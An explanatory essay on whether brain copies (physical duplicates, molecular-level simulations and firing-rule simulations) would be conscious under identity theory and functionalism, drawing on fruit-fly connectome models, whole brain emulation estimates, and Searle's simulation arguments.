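# Simulating the brain's matter or its process, and whether consciousness reduces to either

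## Three ways to copy a brain, and what reduction means

Whether a copy of a human brain would have experiences depends on what it shares with the original. It might share the brain's matter, or only the brain's pattern of activity. Even reductionists, who hold that consciousness is nothing over and above physical or functional facts, disagree about which of these counts. Some identify an experience with physical events in the brain, so they have reason to deny that a computer could have the experience by calculating those events. Others identify it with a role that the events play, whatever the events consist of, which gives them reason to think a computer could.

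A single neuron is enough to show how the options differ. A neuron is a cell that receives chemical signals from other cells. These signals open channels in its membrane, letting sodium and potassium ions (charged atoms) pass through, which changes the voltage across the membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, meaning it sends a brief electrical pulse towards other cells.

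An engineer could copy this cell by assembling the same kinds of molecules in the same arrangement. The result would be a second neuron, with real sodium moving through real channels. A whole brain built this way would be a *physical duplicate*.

She could also write a program that calculates what the molecules do, such as how many sodium ions enter a cell in the next microsecond, which proteins change shape as a result, and what the voltage is after that. A program that does this for all the brain's cells is a *substrate simulation*. The substrate of a process is the physical stuff and mechanisms in which it takes place.

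Her cheapest choice is to drop the chemistry and keep a rule for when the neuron fires. In a simple version, each incoming connection *i* has a strength wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 if a pulse has just arrived on that connection and 0 if not. The neuron fires when

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ > θ,

where θ is the threshold. A program that applies some such rule to every neuron, and passes each pulse on to the neurons downstream, is a *process simulation*. It reproduces the pattern of states and transitions that the brain goes through and leaves out what the brain consists of.

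A substrate simulation, despite its name, contains none of the substrate. When the program calculates that a thousand sodium ions have entered the cell, no sodium moves. Transistors switch in a silicon chip, and a programmer reads the result as a number of ions. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes neural simulation as an observer taking the contents of a computer's memory to stand for membrane voltages, connection strengths and the like. It reserves "duplicate" for a system that also reproduces the brain's physical makeup. By that standard, the molecular program is no closer to being a brain than the firing rule is, because both are calculations, though the molecular program includes more detail about the brain.

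They also differ enormously in how much computation they need. *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, an online essay that separates atom-level simulation from coarser kinds, estimates that an exact quantum simulation of a brain's atoms on an ordinary (non-quantum) computer would take more operations per time step than the observable universe has atoms. Approximate methods, whose operation count grows with the cube of the number of atoms, would still need about 10⁷⁵ operations per step. The atom-perfect version is therefore feasible only in thought experiments, though a program that treated the molecules more roughly could need far less computation.

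### Consciousness, intelligence and reports

A system is conscious, in the sense that matters for these copies, if there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness, or experience, and they use *qualia* for its felt qualities, such as how red looks or how a burn feels.

The everyday word is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* has the example of a cyclist who suddenly realises that he has crossed a bridge, followed a twisting path and avoided the traffic, and remembers none of it. He was certainly perceiving the road. Yet he was on "automatic pilot", and the entry reserves the word "awareness" for his condition, as against the full consciousness that people find so hard to fit into a physical picture. (The example does not settle whether the cyclist had no experience of the bridge or had one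 and forgot it.)

Intelligence is a separate matter. The same entry describes a robot aeroplane that finds its way from Melbourne to Sydney. Its electronic map functions as beliefs, its instruction to reach Sydney functions as a desire, and feedback corrects its course when the wind pushes it off. We can explain everything the aeroplane does in this way without saying whether it feels anything.

Reports and other behaviour can also fail to match experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that few philosophers now equate pain with a tendency to wince and groan, because a person with a strong enough motive can hide excruciating pain and a good actor can display pain he does not feel. Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) argues more generally that we learn little about what pain is from how we verify that an animal is in pain, just as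 people can tell that a stove is hot without measuring the energy of its molecules.

If the three copies of a brain are accurate, and each has a body or a loudspeaker to answer with, all three will say they are in pain when someone damages them, because the original would have said so. We therefore need a theory of what experience is to decide which of them are conscious, since we cannot decide from their testimony.

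### Reduction by identity and reduction by role

To reduce water to chemistry is to hold that water is nothing more than H₂O molecules. This identity claim is stronger than the claim that water and H₂O always occur together. Putnam illustrated the difference with light. Anyone who thinks light merely accompanies electromagnetic radiation must still explain what light is and why it accompanies the radiation. Identifying light with the radiation removes the need for both explanations.

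Other reductions identify the role a thing plays and what fills that role, and what fills it can vary from case to case. A heart is whatever pumps an animal's blood, and a device of metal and plastic can do that as well as a muscle can. Biologists spent decades speaking of genes as whatever passes a trait from parent to offspring before they knew that DNA does this. In some viruses, RNA does it instead.

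The kind of reduction determines what counts as another instance of the thing being reduced. If a planet's rivers held a liquid that looked like water and quenched thirst but had a different chemical make-up, most philosophers would deny that it was water. But a pump that looks nothing like a heart may still serve as one. So before asking whether a simulated brain would be conscious, we have to ask whether consciousness depends more on what something is made of, as water does, or on what it does, as a heart does.

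Identity theorists favor the comparison with water. The modern form of their view goes back to U. T. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956). A familiar objection at the time was that people can describe their sensations while knowing nothing about their brains. Place accepted this but denied that it shows sensations aren't brain processes. "A cloud is a mass of water droplets" is true, even though the two expressions differ in meaning and people had to learn the fact by observation.

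Place proposed an explanatory test for deciding when two things that go together are really one. We say that lightning is a motion of electric charges through the air because that motion produces the light that makes an onlooker report a flash, and so directly explains the ordinary observation. The tides follow the moon, but we don't say that they are the moon, because the moon doesn't directly explain what a man measuring the water level observes. By the same test, consciousness is a brain process if brain processes explain what people report when they look inward. Place thought this was less difficult than it seems, because a person who reports a green after-image need not have anything green inside him. He is having the sort of experience he normally has when he looks at a green patch. Critics answer that explaining the report may leave the experience itself unexplained, a worry philosophers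 call the explanatory gap.

Smart (1959) argued in *Sensations and Brain Processes* that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes and "nothing over and above" them. His main reason was economy. If sensations were something extra, nature would need special laws to tie them to arrangements of billions of neurons, and he could not believe in laws so unlike the rest of physics. He admitted that this was largely "a confession of faith". The argument also supports reduction in general rather than reduction to the brain's matter in particular, since a reductionist who ties experience to a functional role doesn't need the extra laws either.

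Smart's account has another gap. He took a person who reports an orange after-image to mean roughly that something is going on in them that resembles what goes on when they really see an orange. This description doesn't specify what that something is. Smart meant it to allow for a brain process, but it also allows for a process in silicon.

### Functionalism and multiple realisability

Functionalists favour the comparison with the heart. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, other mental states and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a crude functional definition of pain, adapted here: there are states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* such that bodily injury tends to cause *x*; *x* tends to cause *y*, *z* and *w*, which stand in for a belief that something is wrong, a wish for it to stop, and anxiety; and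 *x* tends to cause a wince or a moan. Pain is whatever state plays the role of *x*. The definition itself uses no mental words and does not mention neurons. If a certain kind of nerve activity plays this role in people, then people are in pain when it occurs, and an android with some other state in the same role would be in pain too.

One mental state may occur in different kinds of matter, a possibility philosophers call *multiple realisability*. Similarly, a box marked "amplifier" on a circuit diagram may stand for a valve or a transistor, and the diagram is correct either way.

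Putnam turned the possibility into an argument against identity theory. If pain were a physical-chemical state of the brain, he wrote, the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of being in that state, and no physically possible creature without pain could ever be in it. Any extraterrestrial that feels pain would have to share the state too. Putnam thought this could be true, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and came out much alike, and evolution might also always arrive at the same physical state for pain. But identity theorists made the same claim about every mental state, so a single counterexample would refute the theory. Hunger would be one if it had a different chemistry in octopuses than in mammals. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that some counterexample existed.

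Instead of a brain state, Putnam proposed a state of a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine with a table that gives the probabilities of the next state and of each output for every combination of internal state and sensory input. On this view, a creature that can feel pain can be described as a machine with the right kind of table, and it is in pain when its inputs fall within a special set, roughly the signals from sensors that detect damage. Putnam added that no such creature can have parts that separately meet the same description, which rules out counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. He also conceded that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, so the proposal depends entirely on which kind of table is the right one and what it takes for a physical thing to have it.

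The octopus argument shows that a very narrow identity theory, on which only human brains can be in pain, is unlikely to be true. Identity theorists have mostly responded by identifying pain with a broader kind of state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory, a man expects his toothache to be quite like his wife's and somewhat like his cat's. He is unsure about an extraterrestrial's, though even there he might look for a similar wave form. Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, defended much the same claims as Smart had fifty years earlier, and Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, considers the dispute still open. The octopus is also weak evidence about computers. Its brain is laid out very differently from a human one, but it too consists of neurons that work by moving ions across membranes, so extending the conclusion to silicon requires another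 argument.

Functionalists need not think that the roles that define mental states are computational. A heart is defined by its function, but no program is a heart, because a heart's function is to move blood and a program moves none. *Computational functionalism* is the narrower view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, explained what is distinctive about this view using the example of digestion. A stomach carries out some computation, as any physical system does, but another machine could carry out the same computation without digesting anything. Computationalists claim that minds differ from stomachs in this way, and that anything that runs the right computation has a mind.

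One can accept that claim without being a reductionist. Chalmers has argued that qualia are non-physical. Someone who shares his view can hold that the right computation always comes with experience because a law of nature connects them, and still think the experience is something more than the computation. Functionalism doesn't require materialism either. Putnam noted that a body together with a soul, if there are souls, could be a probabilistic automaton.

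### What each view implies for the copies

The table covers only accurate, running copies, and it divides computational functionalists by how much detail they think the right computation needs. *Two flavors of computational functionalism* similarly distinguishes a "theoretical" version, which holds that a simulation down to the atoms would be conscious, from a "practical" one, which holds that a much coarser simulation would be enough.

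| View | Physical duplicate | Substrate simulation | Process simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Conscious | Not conscious, unless the relevant physical process also occurs in the computer | Not conscious, with the same exception |
| Functionalism in general | Conscious | Conscious if states of the running computer really fill the causal roles | Conscious if they do so and the simulation leaves out no role that matters |
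| Computational functionalism, coarse detail enough | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Computational functionalism, fine detail needed | Conscious | Conscious | Not conscious |

Nobody in the table denies that the physical duplicate is conscious. A reductionist could hardly deny it, because the duplicate has every physical and functional property of the brain that experience could depend on.

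The table has no row for someone who accepts the process simulation and rejects the substrate simulation, and a functionalist would find that combination hard to defend. As Chalmers pointed out, a system that runs a complicated computation also runs many simpler ones at the same time. In the single-neuron example, the molecular program passes through a vast number of states, each a long list of positions, charges and concentrations. We can sort these states into two groups, "firing" if the simulated voltage has crossed the threshold and "silent" if it has not. If real neurons follow the firing rule, and the program calculates their chemistry correctly, then the two groups follow the rule too, both for the inputs that actually arrive and for any others that might have arrived. So a computer that runs the molecular program also runs the firing rule. The same is true for every neuron, so the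 substrate simulation contains the process simulation. A functionalist who thinks that the process is enough for experience should therefore accept that the substrate simulation is enough too.

Suppose instead that the firing rule only approximates how real neurons behave. Then the molecular program runs a slightly different process, but one closer to the brain's, so it would be odd to count the difference as a flaw.

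The inference usually holds, but a functionalist might accept the process simulation and reject the molecular one by adding a further requirement. Chalmers suggests that each component of a computation should correspond to a distinct physical region of the machine that runs it. A process simulation can give each neuron's firing state its own place in memory, but in a molecular simulation that state may exist only as a property of thousands of scattered numbers. More strictly, Kanai and Ma require the groups of states to be real causal divisions in the machine, independent of how an observer labels them. Speed could also matter. The essay's "practical" view is about a simulation that keeps pace with the real world, which an atom-level program could not do.

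Accepting that a substrate simulation would be conscious does not commit someone to accepting the same of a process simulation. A process simulation contains no molecular program, and if experience depends on something in the chemistry that the firing rule omits, the copy needs that extra detail. Accepting only the substrate simulation is therefore the more cautious position, though the essay describes it as a departure from the spirit of functionalism. Functionalists had hoped to explain the mind at a level of description above biology and below behaviour, but this position requires the simulation to include the biology, even if only in numerical form.

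An identity theorist can reject both simulations for the same reason. If pain is a certain process in neurons, then a computer that calculates the process is not in pain, because the process is not taking place in the computer. A more detailed calculation would not change this. How firm this verdict is depends on which physical kind the theorist identifies with consciousness. Kanai and Ma list some candidates that a digital simulation may lack, including electromagnetic fields, quantum processes and metabolic cycles. If consciousness were a pattern in an electromagnetic field, a laboratory might produce that pattern in a device with no neurons. The identity theorist would then have to count the device as conscious while still denying that even the most detailed brain simulation ever run was conscious.

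## What brain simulations copy so far

The molecular program and the firing rule lie near opposite ends of a scale of detail, and most work on brain simulation falls between them. The usual guide to this scale is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It lists eleven levels of detail at which a computer could model a human brain, with rough estimates of the computing resources most of them would require. In the table below, a synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, and the last column assumes that the program runs as fast as a living brain.

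| Level | What the program keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing in the abstract | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the connections between them | 0.00003 | No estimate |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
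| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins fit together | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they sit | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
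| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate |

From level 4 on, each level includes what the previous one does and adds something. A process simulation that uses the firing rule is at level 4. A full substrate simulation is at level 10 or 11, although a level 5 model already contains some of the brain's physics.

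Sandberg and Bostrom use "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a system's behaviour, at whatever level the modeller has chosen. What they call a mere simulation may reproduce the behaviour through different internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the definition and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that it had none.

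This definition does not require an emulation to be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom use a separate term, "mind emulation", for an emulation that has the same kind of experiences the original brain would have had. They noted that mind emulation presupposes multiple realisability and left it out of their analysis.

The coarser levels can work only if the brain has *scale separation*, meaning that its large-scale behaviour is not sensitive to the small-scale details the model drops. Computers have this property, since we can predict what a program will do next from the bits in memory without following the electrons. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies keep changing the large flow. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, no coarse model can be an emulation, however many neurons it has.

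In an informal poll, workshop participants generally put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be needed, at least at first. But the workshop had left the theory of mind off its agenda, so these opinions were about reproducing what a brain does and carry little weight on whether a simulation would have experiences.

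Randal Koene, who took part, later denied that the result was a roadmap. In *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he objected that it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not address how to find out what an unknown part does. An engineer would have the same difficulty with a sharp photograph of a circuit board whose components were unlabelled.

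### The cost of simulating every atom

*Two flavors of computational functionalism*, by Euan McLean, distinguishes "theoretical" from "practical" computational functionalism based on which of these levels could actually be simulated. The theoretical claim concerns an atom-perfect simulation, however much computing power that takes. The practical claim covers only coarser simulations that could run at the speed of real life on a classical (non-quantum) computer small enough to fit on the Earth's surface.

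McLean's estimate of the cost of the atomic version starts from a brain of N = 10²⁶ atoms. In quantum mechanics, a complete description of many particles needs a separate number for every combination of their individual states. If each atom had only two possible states, there would be 2ᴺ combinations, so an exact calculation on a classical computer would need roughly 2ᴺ operations for each time step:

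2^(10²⁶) ≈ 10^(3 × 10²⁵).

That is a 1 followed by about 3 × 10²⁵ zeros, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe, around 10⁸⁰, has only 80 zeros. The estimate understates the computation needed, since real atoms have more than two states, and McLean assumes one time step per simulated second, although molecules move noticeably in far less time.

The requirement that does the damage is exactness. With approximate methods, whose cost grows as N³, 10²⁶ atoms come to 10⁷⁸ operations per step, a thousand times the essay's 10⁷⁵, which is apparently a slip. If we also give up quantum mechanics and treat molecules as small moving bodies, the cost falls much further. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 10 assumes 10²⁵ molecules, a thousand operations per molecule per step, and 10¹⁵ steps per second:

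10²⁵ × 10³ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴³ operations per second.

This estimate assumes that the computation per molecule stays fixed as the number of molecules grows, which is reasonable only if each molecule interacts mainly with its neighbours. It is still 10²⁵ times the estimate for a spiking network.

These figures limit what people can build, but they don't count against the theoretical claim, because a simulation might be conscious if it ran even if nobody can build a computer to run it. McLean adds that a quantum computer might reduce the computation required until it was proportional to N, though the practical claim doesn't cover such machines. The estimate does establish that an exact atomic simulation on a classical computer will never provide evidence either way. Any brain simulation that people run on a classical computer will be coarse and leave out some of the biology. The sequel *Is the mind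 a program?* points out that such a simulation needs a level of description at which the brain's next state follows from its last without the missing biology, and brains may or may not have such a level.

### Large simulations and faithful ones

Level 4 models of human size already exist. In 2024, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. Nobody knew how the neurons in a human brain are wired, so the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The researchers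 copied the size of a human brain and a rough plan of its long-distance connections, but had to guess the rest.

A better copy needs a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers make one by preserving a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photographing the slices with an electron microscope, and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct it. The largest human sample imaged at this resolution is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Researchers have also imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which contains about 120,000 neurons.

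Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. There are about ten of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and several of the adult fruit fly. Recording the activity of a whole brain is harder than mapping it. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's individual neurons at once, and even in the worm the figure is about half. So for the fly, the largest animal with a finished map, modellers know the wiring far better than they know what its neurons do, which is the problem Koene described.

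### A fruit fly brain at level 4

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how far the wiring would take them. They used the connectome of a female fly, with 127,400 neurons and some 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same simple dynamics, known as *leaky integrate-and-fire*. Each neuron *i* has a voltage vᵢ and an input gᵢ, which obey

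dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

and whenever a neuron *j* that connects to *i* fires, gᵢ jumps by an amount wⱼᵢ. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value V_rest, −52 millivolts, over a time T of 20 milliseconds. Input pushes the voltage up or down and itself fades over τ = 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. This is the firing rule with a memory, because pulses that arrive close together add up and old ones wear off.

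The connection strength wⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, times 0.275 millivolts, with a plus sign if *j* excites other neurons and a minus sign if it inhibits them. Software had predicted the sign from the synapses' appearance, which gives clues to the chemical they release. Solving the equations shows that about 160 excitatory synapses must deliver their pulses together to make a resting neuron fire with a single volley. Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275 themselves, setting it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons gave a strong response in one motor neuron, MN9. The other values came from earlier measurements and models.

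The neuron MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the simulated sugar sensors fired at 100 pulses a second, MN9 fired in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 of 100 runs. So the result depended on the fly's particular wiring.

They also made predictions about living flies. The model predicted that a little-studied group of taste neurons, which others had thought attractive, would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong. Experiments confirmed both parts. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model predicted that only the better-connected of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly excite a particular cell. Recordings from flies confirmed this, although a glance at the map would suggest that both groups excite the cell, since they connect to it directly, through 103 and 78 synapses.

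Reports give the model's overall accuracy as either 91% or 95%. The 91% is from the paper, where Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions against experiments and 91% of them held. The 95% appears in the announcement of a later project, which Human Progress carried as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*. It states that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The paper has no such overall figure, but the number probably comes from its largest experiment. The researchers altered flies so that light would switch on one type of neuron at a time, and watched whether the proboscis rose. The model predicted that 11 types would raise it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%.

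Both percentages make the model look better than it is. Only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model found 10 of the 14, which is good, but less impressive than 95% suggests. The paper's accuracy on its other predictions is 84%. The predictions cover only two circuits and concern matters such as whether a given neuron responds to water, so none of the figures measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

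The model also fails in ways that point to what it leaves out. One neuron type, Phantom, makes real flies extend the proboscis, apparently by silencing a cell that holds the movement back. This can't happen in the model, because every neuron is silent until something excites it, so no cell is holding the movement back. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but hardly at all in the model. The model has no neuropeptides, which are slow-acting chemical signals. When the researchers blocked a gene that cells need to make them, the flies behaved as if Usnea itself had been switched off.

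### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that aims to copy brains into software, showed a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when simulated dust settles on them, and then eats. Its brain is the 2024 model, whose lead author now works at the company. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the fly works. The body is an existing simulation with 87 joints. In each cycle, taste and dust activate the matching sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and a few of its output neurons then steer the body for another 15.

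Those few output neurons set the speed and direction of walking and start grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the gait of real flies, move the legs. The company compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Eon's engineers used only a small selection of the more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, and chose by hand how strongly these should affect the body. They also connected a model of the visual system, but call its activity "decorative" for now because it barely influences what the simulated fly does.

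The brain model determines when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but much of what makes the video lifelike comes from elsewhere. The announcement's phrase "brain upload" is hard to square with the technical account, in which Eon Systems warns against reading the result as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full behaviour. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted at the time that the company had released code for the brain model, which was largely published already, but not for the new part, its connection to the body.

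In September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus released a more complete map, version 1.0 of a male fly's connectome. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so a simulated brain could in principle drive the legs through the fly's own wiring.

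Within days, programmers had the network playing video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one who fed each frame of *Doom* to the network's sensory neurons, used its activity to control the game, and stimulated two dopamine cells whenever the player took damage. Another programmer had the network play *Super Mario 64*, and Mario jumped around and ran into walls.

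In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the code behind these demonstrations where he could find it, and concluded that most of them show no working loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* player had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the programmers had trained a flexible extra network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until the output looked right. Such training can get a result out of almost any sufficiently rich network. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed this experimentally. They took a network based on the worm's connectome, trained a second network to translate its activity, and made a virtual fly walk, even though worms have no legs.

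A game-playing fly would therefore need the control that Shiu and colleagues ran. If the network plays equally well with its connections scrambled, the fly's wiring does not explain the play. Predictions about living animals are better evidence, and new ones continue to appear. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a connectome-based model of grooming that identified a type of inhibitory neuron. When researchers activated these neurons in real flies, the flies stopped grooming almost at once.

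Mineault also states flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His analysis supports the first claim well. The second follows from his list of missing parts only if at least one of those parts is necessary for experience.

### What the models leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. The fly models have large gaps, most of which affect behaviour.

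The simulated neurons are nearly interchangeable, whereas real ones differ in shape, ion channels and response speed, and some never fire pulses. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two cells but not the strength or delay of each, as Mineault points out. It also misses gap junctions, which pass current directly between cells. Shiu and colleagues therefore warn that their model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong, and prefer to interpret broad differences between conditions.

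The 2024 fly model also lacks plasticity, the lasting change in connections through which animals learn. After a hundred bitter tastes, the simulated fly responds to the next one just as it did to the first. The model has no neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. It includes the neurons that release dopamine but treats them as ordinary excitatory cells. A hungry fly reacts differently from a full one to the same drop of sugar, but the model doesn't represent hunger.

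Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are also missing. Their importance for brain function is still poorly understood, so nobody knows how much a model loses by leaving them out.

An omission could affect experience alone only if restoring what is missing would leave every pulse and movement unchanged. Hunger signals and learning clearly fail this test. Metabolism is a harder case. A living neuron burns fuel to pump ions back across its membrane and stops firing if the fuel runs out, whereas an equation returns a simulated neuron to −52 millivolts. As long as the fly is well fed, leaving out the pumps may not change anything it does. Yet if consciousness depends on cells keeping themselves alive, as some biological naturalists hold, this omission could matter more than all the others. Leaving out the brain's electromagnetic field could also affect experience alone, to the extent that neurons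 fire the same way without it.

A simulation can also leave out internal organisation without any visible effect on behaviour. Eon's walking controllers produce a convincing gait through a process that need not resemble the one in a fly's nerve cord. A functionalist who defines mental states by their internal roles could find something missing from such a simulation, even if the virtual legs moved exactly as real ones do.

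Engineers will find the gaps in behaviour, because a model without hunger eventually does something no fly would do. Zanichelli and colleagues want stricter tests, including how a model responds when researchers disturb particular neurons, and these would also expose many differences in internal organisation. But if a model passes every such test without metabolism, the tests give no reason to add it. Moving to level 6 anyway would only add numbers that represent sugars, without the program burning any.

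## Whether a simulation has the properties of what it simulates

The philosopher John Searle thought that a computer simulation only models a thing and never produces it, and that people forget this only when the thing is a mind. In 1980 he remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench them or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, or a simulation of pain to produce pain. He also argued that a computer could simulate every step of lactation without producing any milk.

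Searle rejected the claim that running the right program is enough to produce a mind. He granted in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that computers can simulate brains, because a computer can simulate anything that someone can describe precisely enough as a series of steps. He also considered it an open empirical question whether a chemistry other than that of neurons could produce a mind.

Applied to consciousness, the rainstorm argument looks like this:

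1. A simulation of a thing does not have the properties of that thing.
2. A computer running a model of a conscious brain is a simulation of a conscious brain.
3. Therefore the computer is not conscious.

The conclusion follows only if premise 1 covers every property, and in that form it is false, as the calculator example will show. The weaker premise that simulating a thing is not enough to have its properties is true, but it shows only that simulating a conscious brain is not enough to make the computer conscious. The computer might still be conscious for another reason, such as going through the right process. Kanai and Ma therefore call the step from "simulation" to "not conscious" invalid. To repair the argument, Searle's side needs to add that consciousness is among the properties that simulations lack.

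### Sums and letters

Suppose a programmer simulates a pocket calculator on her laptop, circuit by circuit. She types 17 + 25, the program calculates what each transistor would do, and 42 appears on a picture of the calculator's display. The simulated calculator has no physical battery or plastic case, but she can use its answer just as she would use one from a physical calculator, so it would be odd to call the answer a simulated sum.

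Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, gives the example of letters that the blogger wrote on a computer and sent as email attachments. They never existed on paper, but he does not regard them as mere simulations of letters. He objects that Searle's side gets its result by choosing the example of rain, which has to consist of water.

These cases refute premise 1 in its general form, but they don't show that consciousness is like sums and letters. A letter is a letter partly because somebody writes it and somebody else can read it, while a headache doesn't seem to depend on a reader.

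### Wet for whom?

The hurricane example is older than Searle's paper. Dennett (1978), in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, used it to explain what simulations are for, alongside a thought experiment about writing a pain program. Nobody expects to get wet near a good simulation of a hurricane, because modellers aren't trying to build something that people could mistake for a hurricane. Similarly, a model of pain that feels nothing might be perfectly good science. Anyone who thinks the model does feel pain is claiming more than modellers usually do, and needs a reason other than the model's accuracy.

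Hofstadter (1981), in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, questioned whether the simulated hurricane is dry. In his dialogue, Sandy, a philosophy student, argues that a detailed enough program could include people on the ground who would experience the wind and rain as we do, and that the storm would be real to them. Chris, a physics student, replies that a simulated hurricane is never really wet, however wet it seems to simulated people.

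Both have a point, because wetness is largely a matter of what water does to other things. Simulated rain soaks simulated coats but not the computer running the simulation, so we can call it wet inside the simulation and not wet outside it. Experience is much harder to treat this way. If we say that a simulated woman's pain is real "to her", we may mean that she feels it. But then the pain exists, and an observer outside the computer would be wrong to deny it. Or we may mean only that some numbers labelled "pain" affect other numbers labelled "woman", which Searle would accept. Sandy's reply works only if the woman feels something, which is the point in dispute.

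Sandy has another reply, which doesn't depend on simulated people. She says we recognise a hurricane by its pattern and effects, and someone who knew how to read the computer's memory would find both there, as broken links and changed values. Chris answers that if we may read the memory however we like, we could call anything a hurricane. Sandy eventually admits that it is "pretty silly" to call the simulation a hurricane, though she is tempted to do so again when she considers one that follows every atom. She thinks the case for thought is better, since thinking already goes on in billions of physically different brains that share a pattern. But those brains also share neurons, so we can't tell from her example whether the pattern or the neurons matter.

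### Chalmers's test

Chalmers offers a general way to sort these cases. Every system has what he calls a *causal topology*, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, regardless of what the parts are made of or how they exert their effects. We can preserve this pattern while moving the system, stretching it, or swapping a small part for another that does the same local job, such as replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. A property is an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves the causal topology.

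A simulation that shares the original's causal topology will have all of its organisational invariants. It may share other properties, but only by accident. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, argues that a computer can simulate a furnace but cannot implement one, because heating is not a computational property. A laptop that simulates a furnace does warm the room slightly, but it would do so whatever it was simulating.

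Digestion requires more than the right causal pattern. As Chalmers points out, metal parts could keep a stomach's causal pattern without breaking down any food. We could exclude the metal parts by defining an enzyme's job as breaking down starch, but that definition names a particular substance and so describes more than a pattern.

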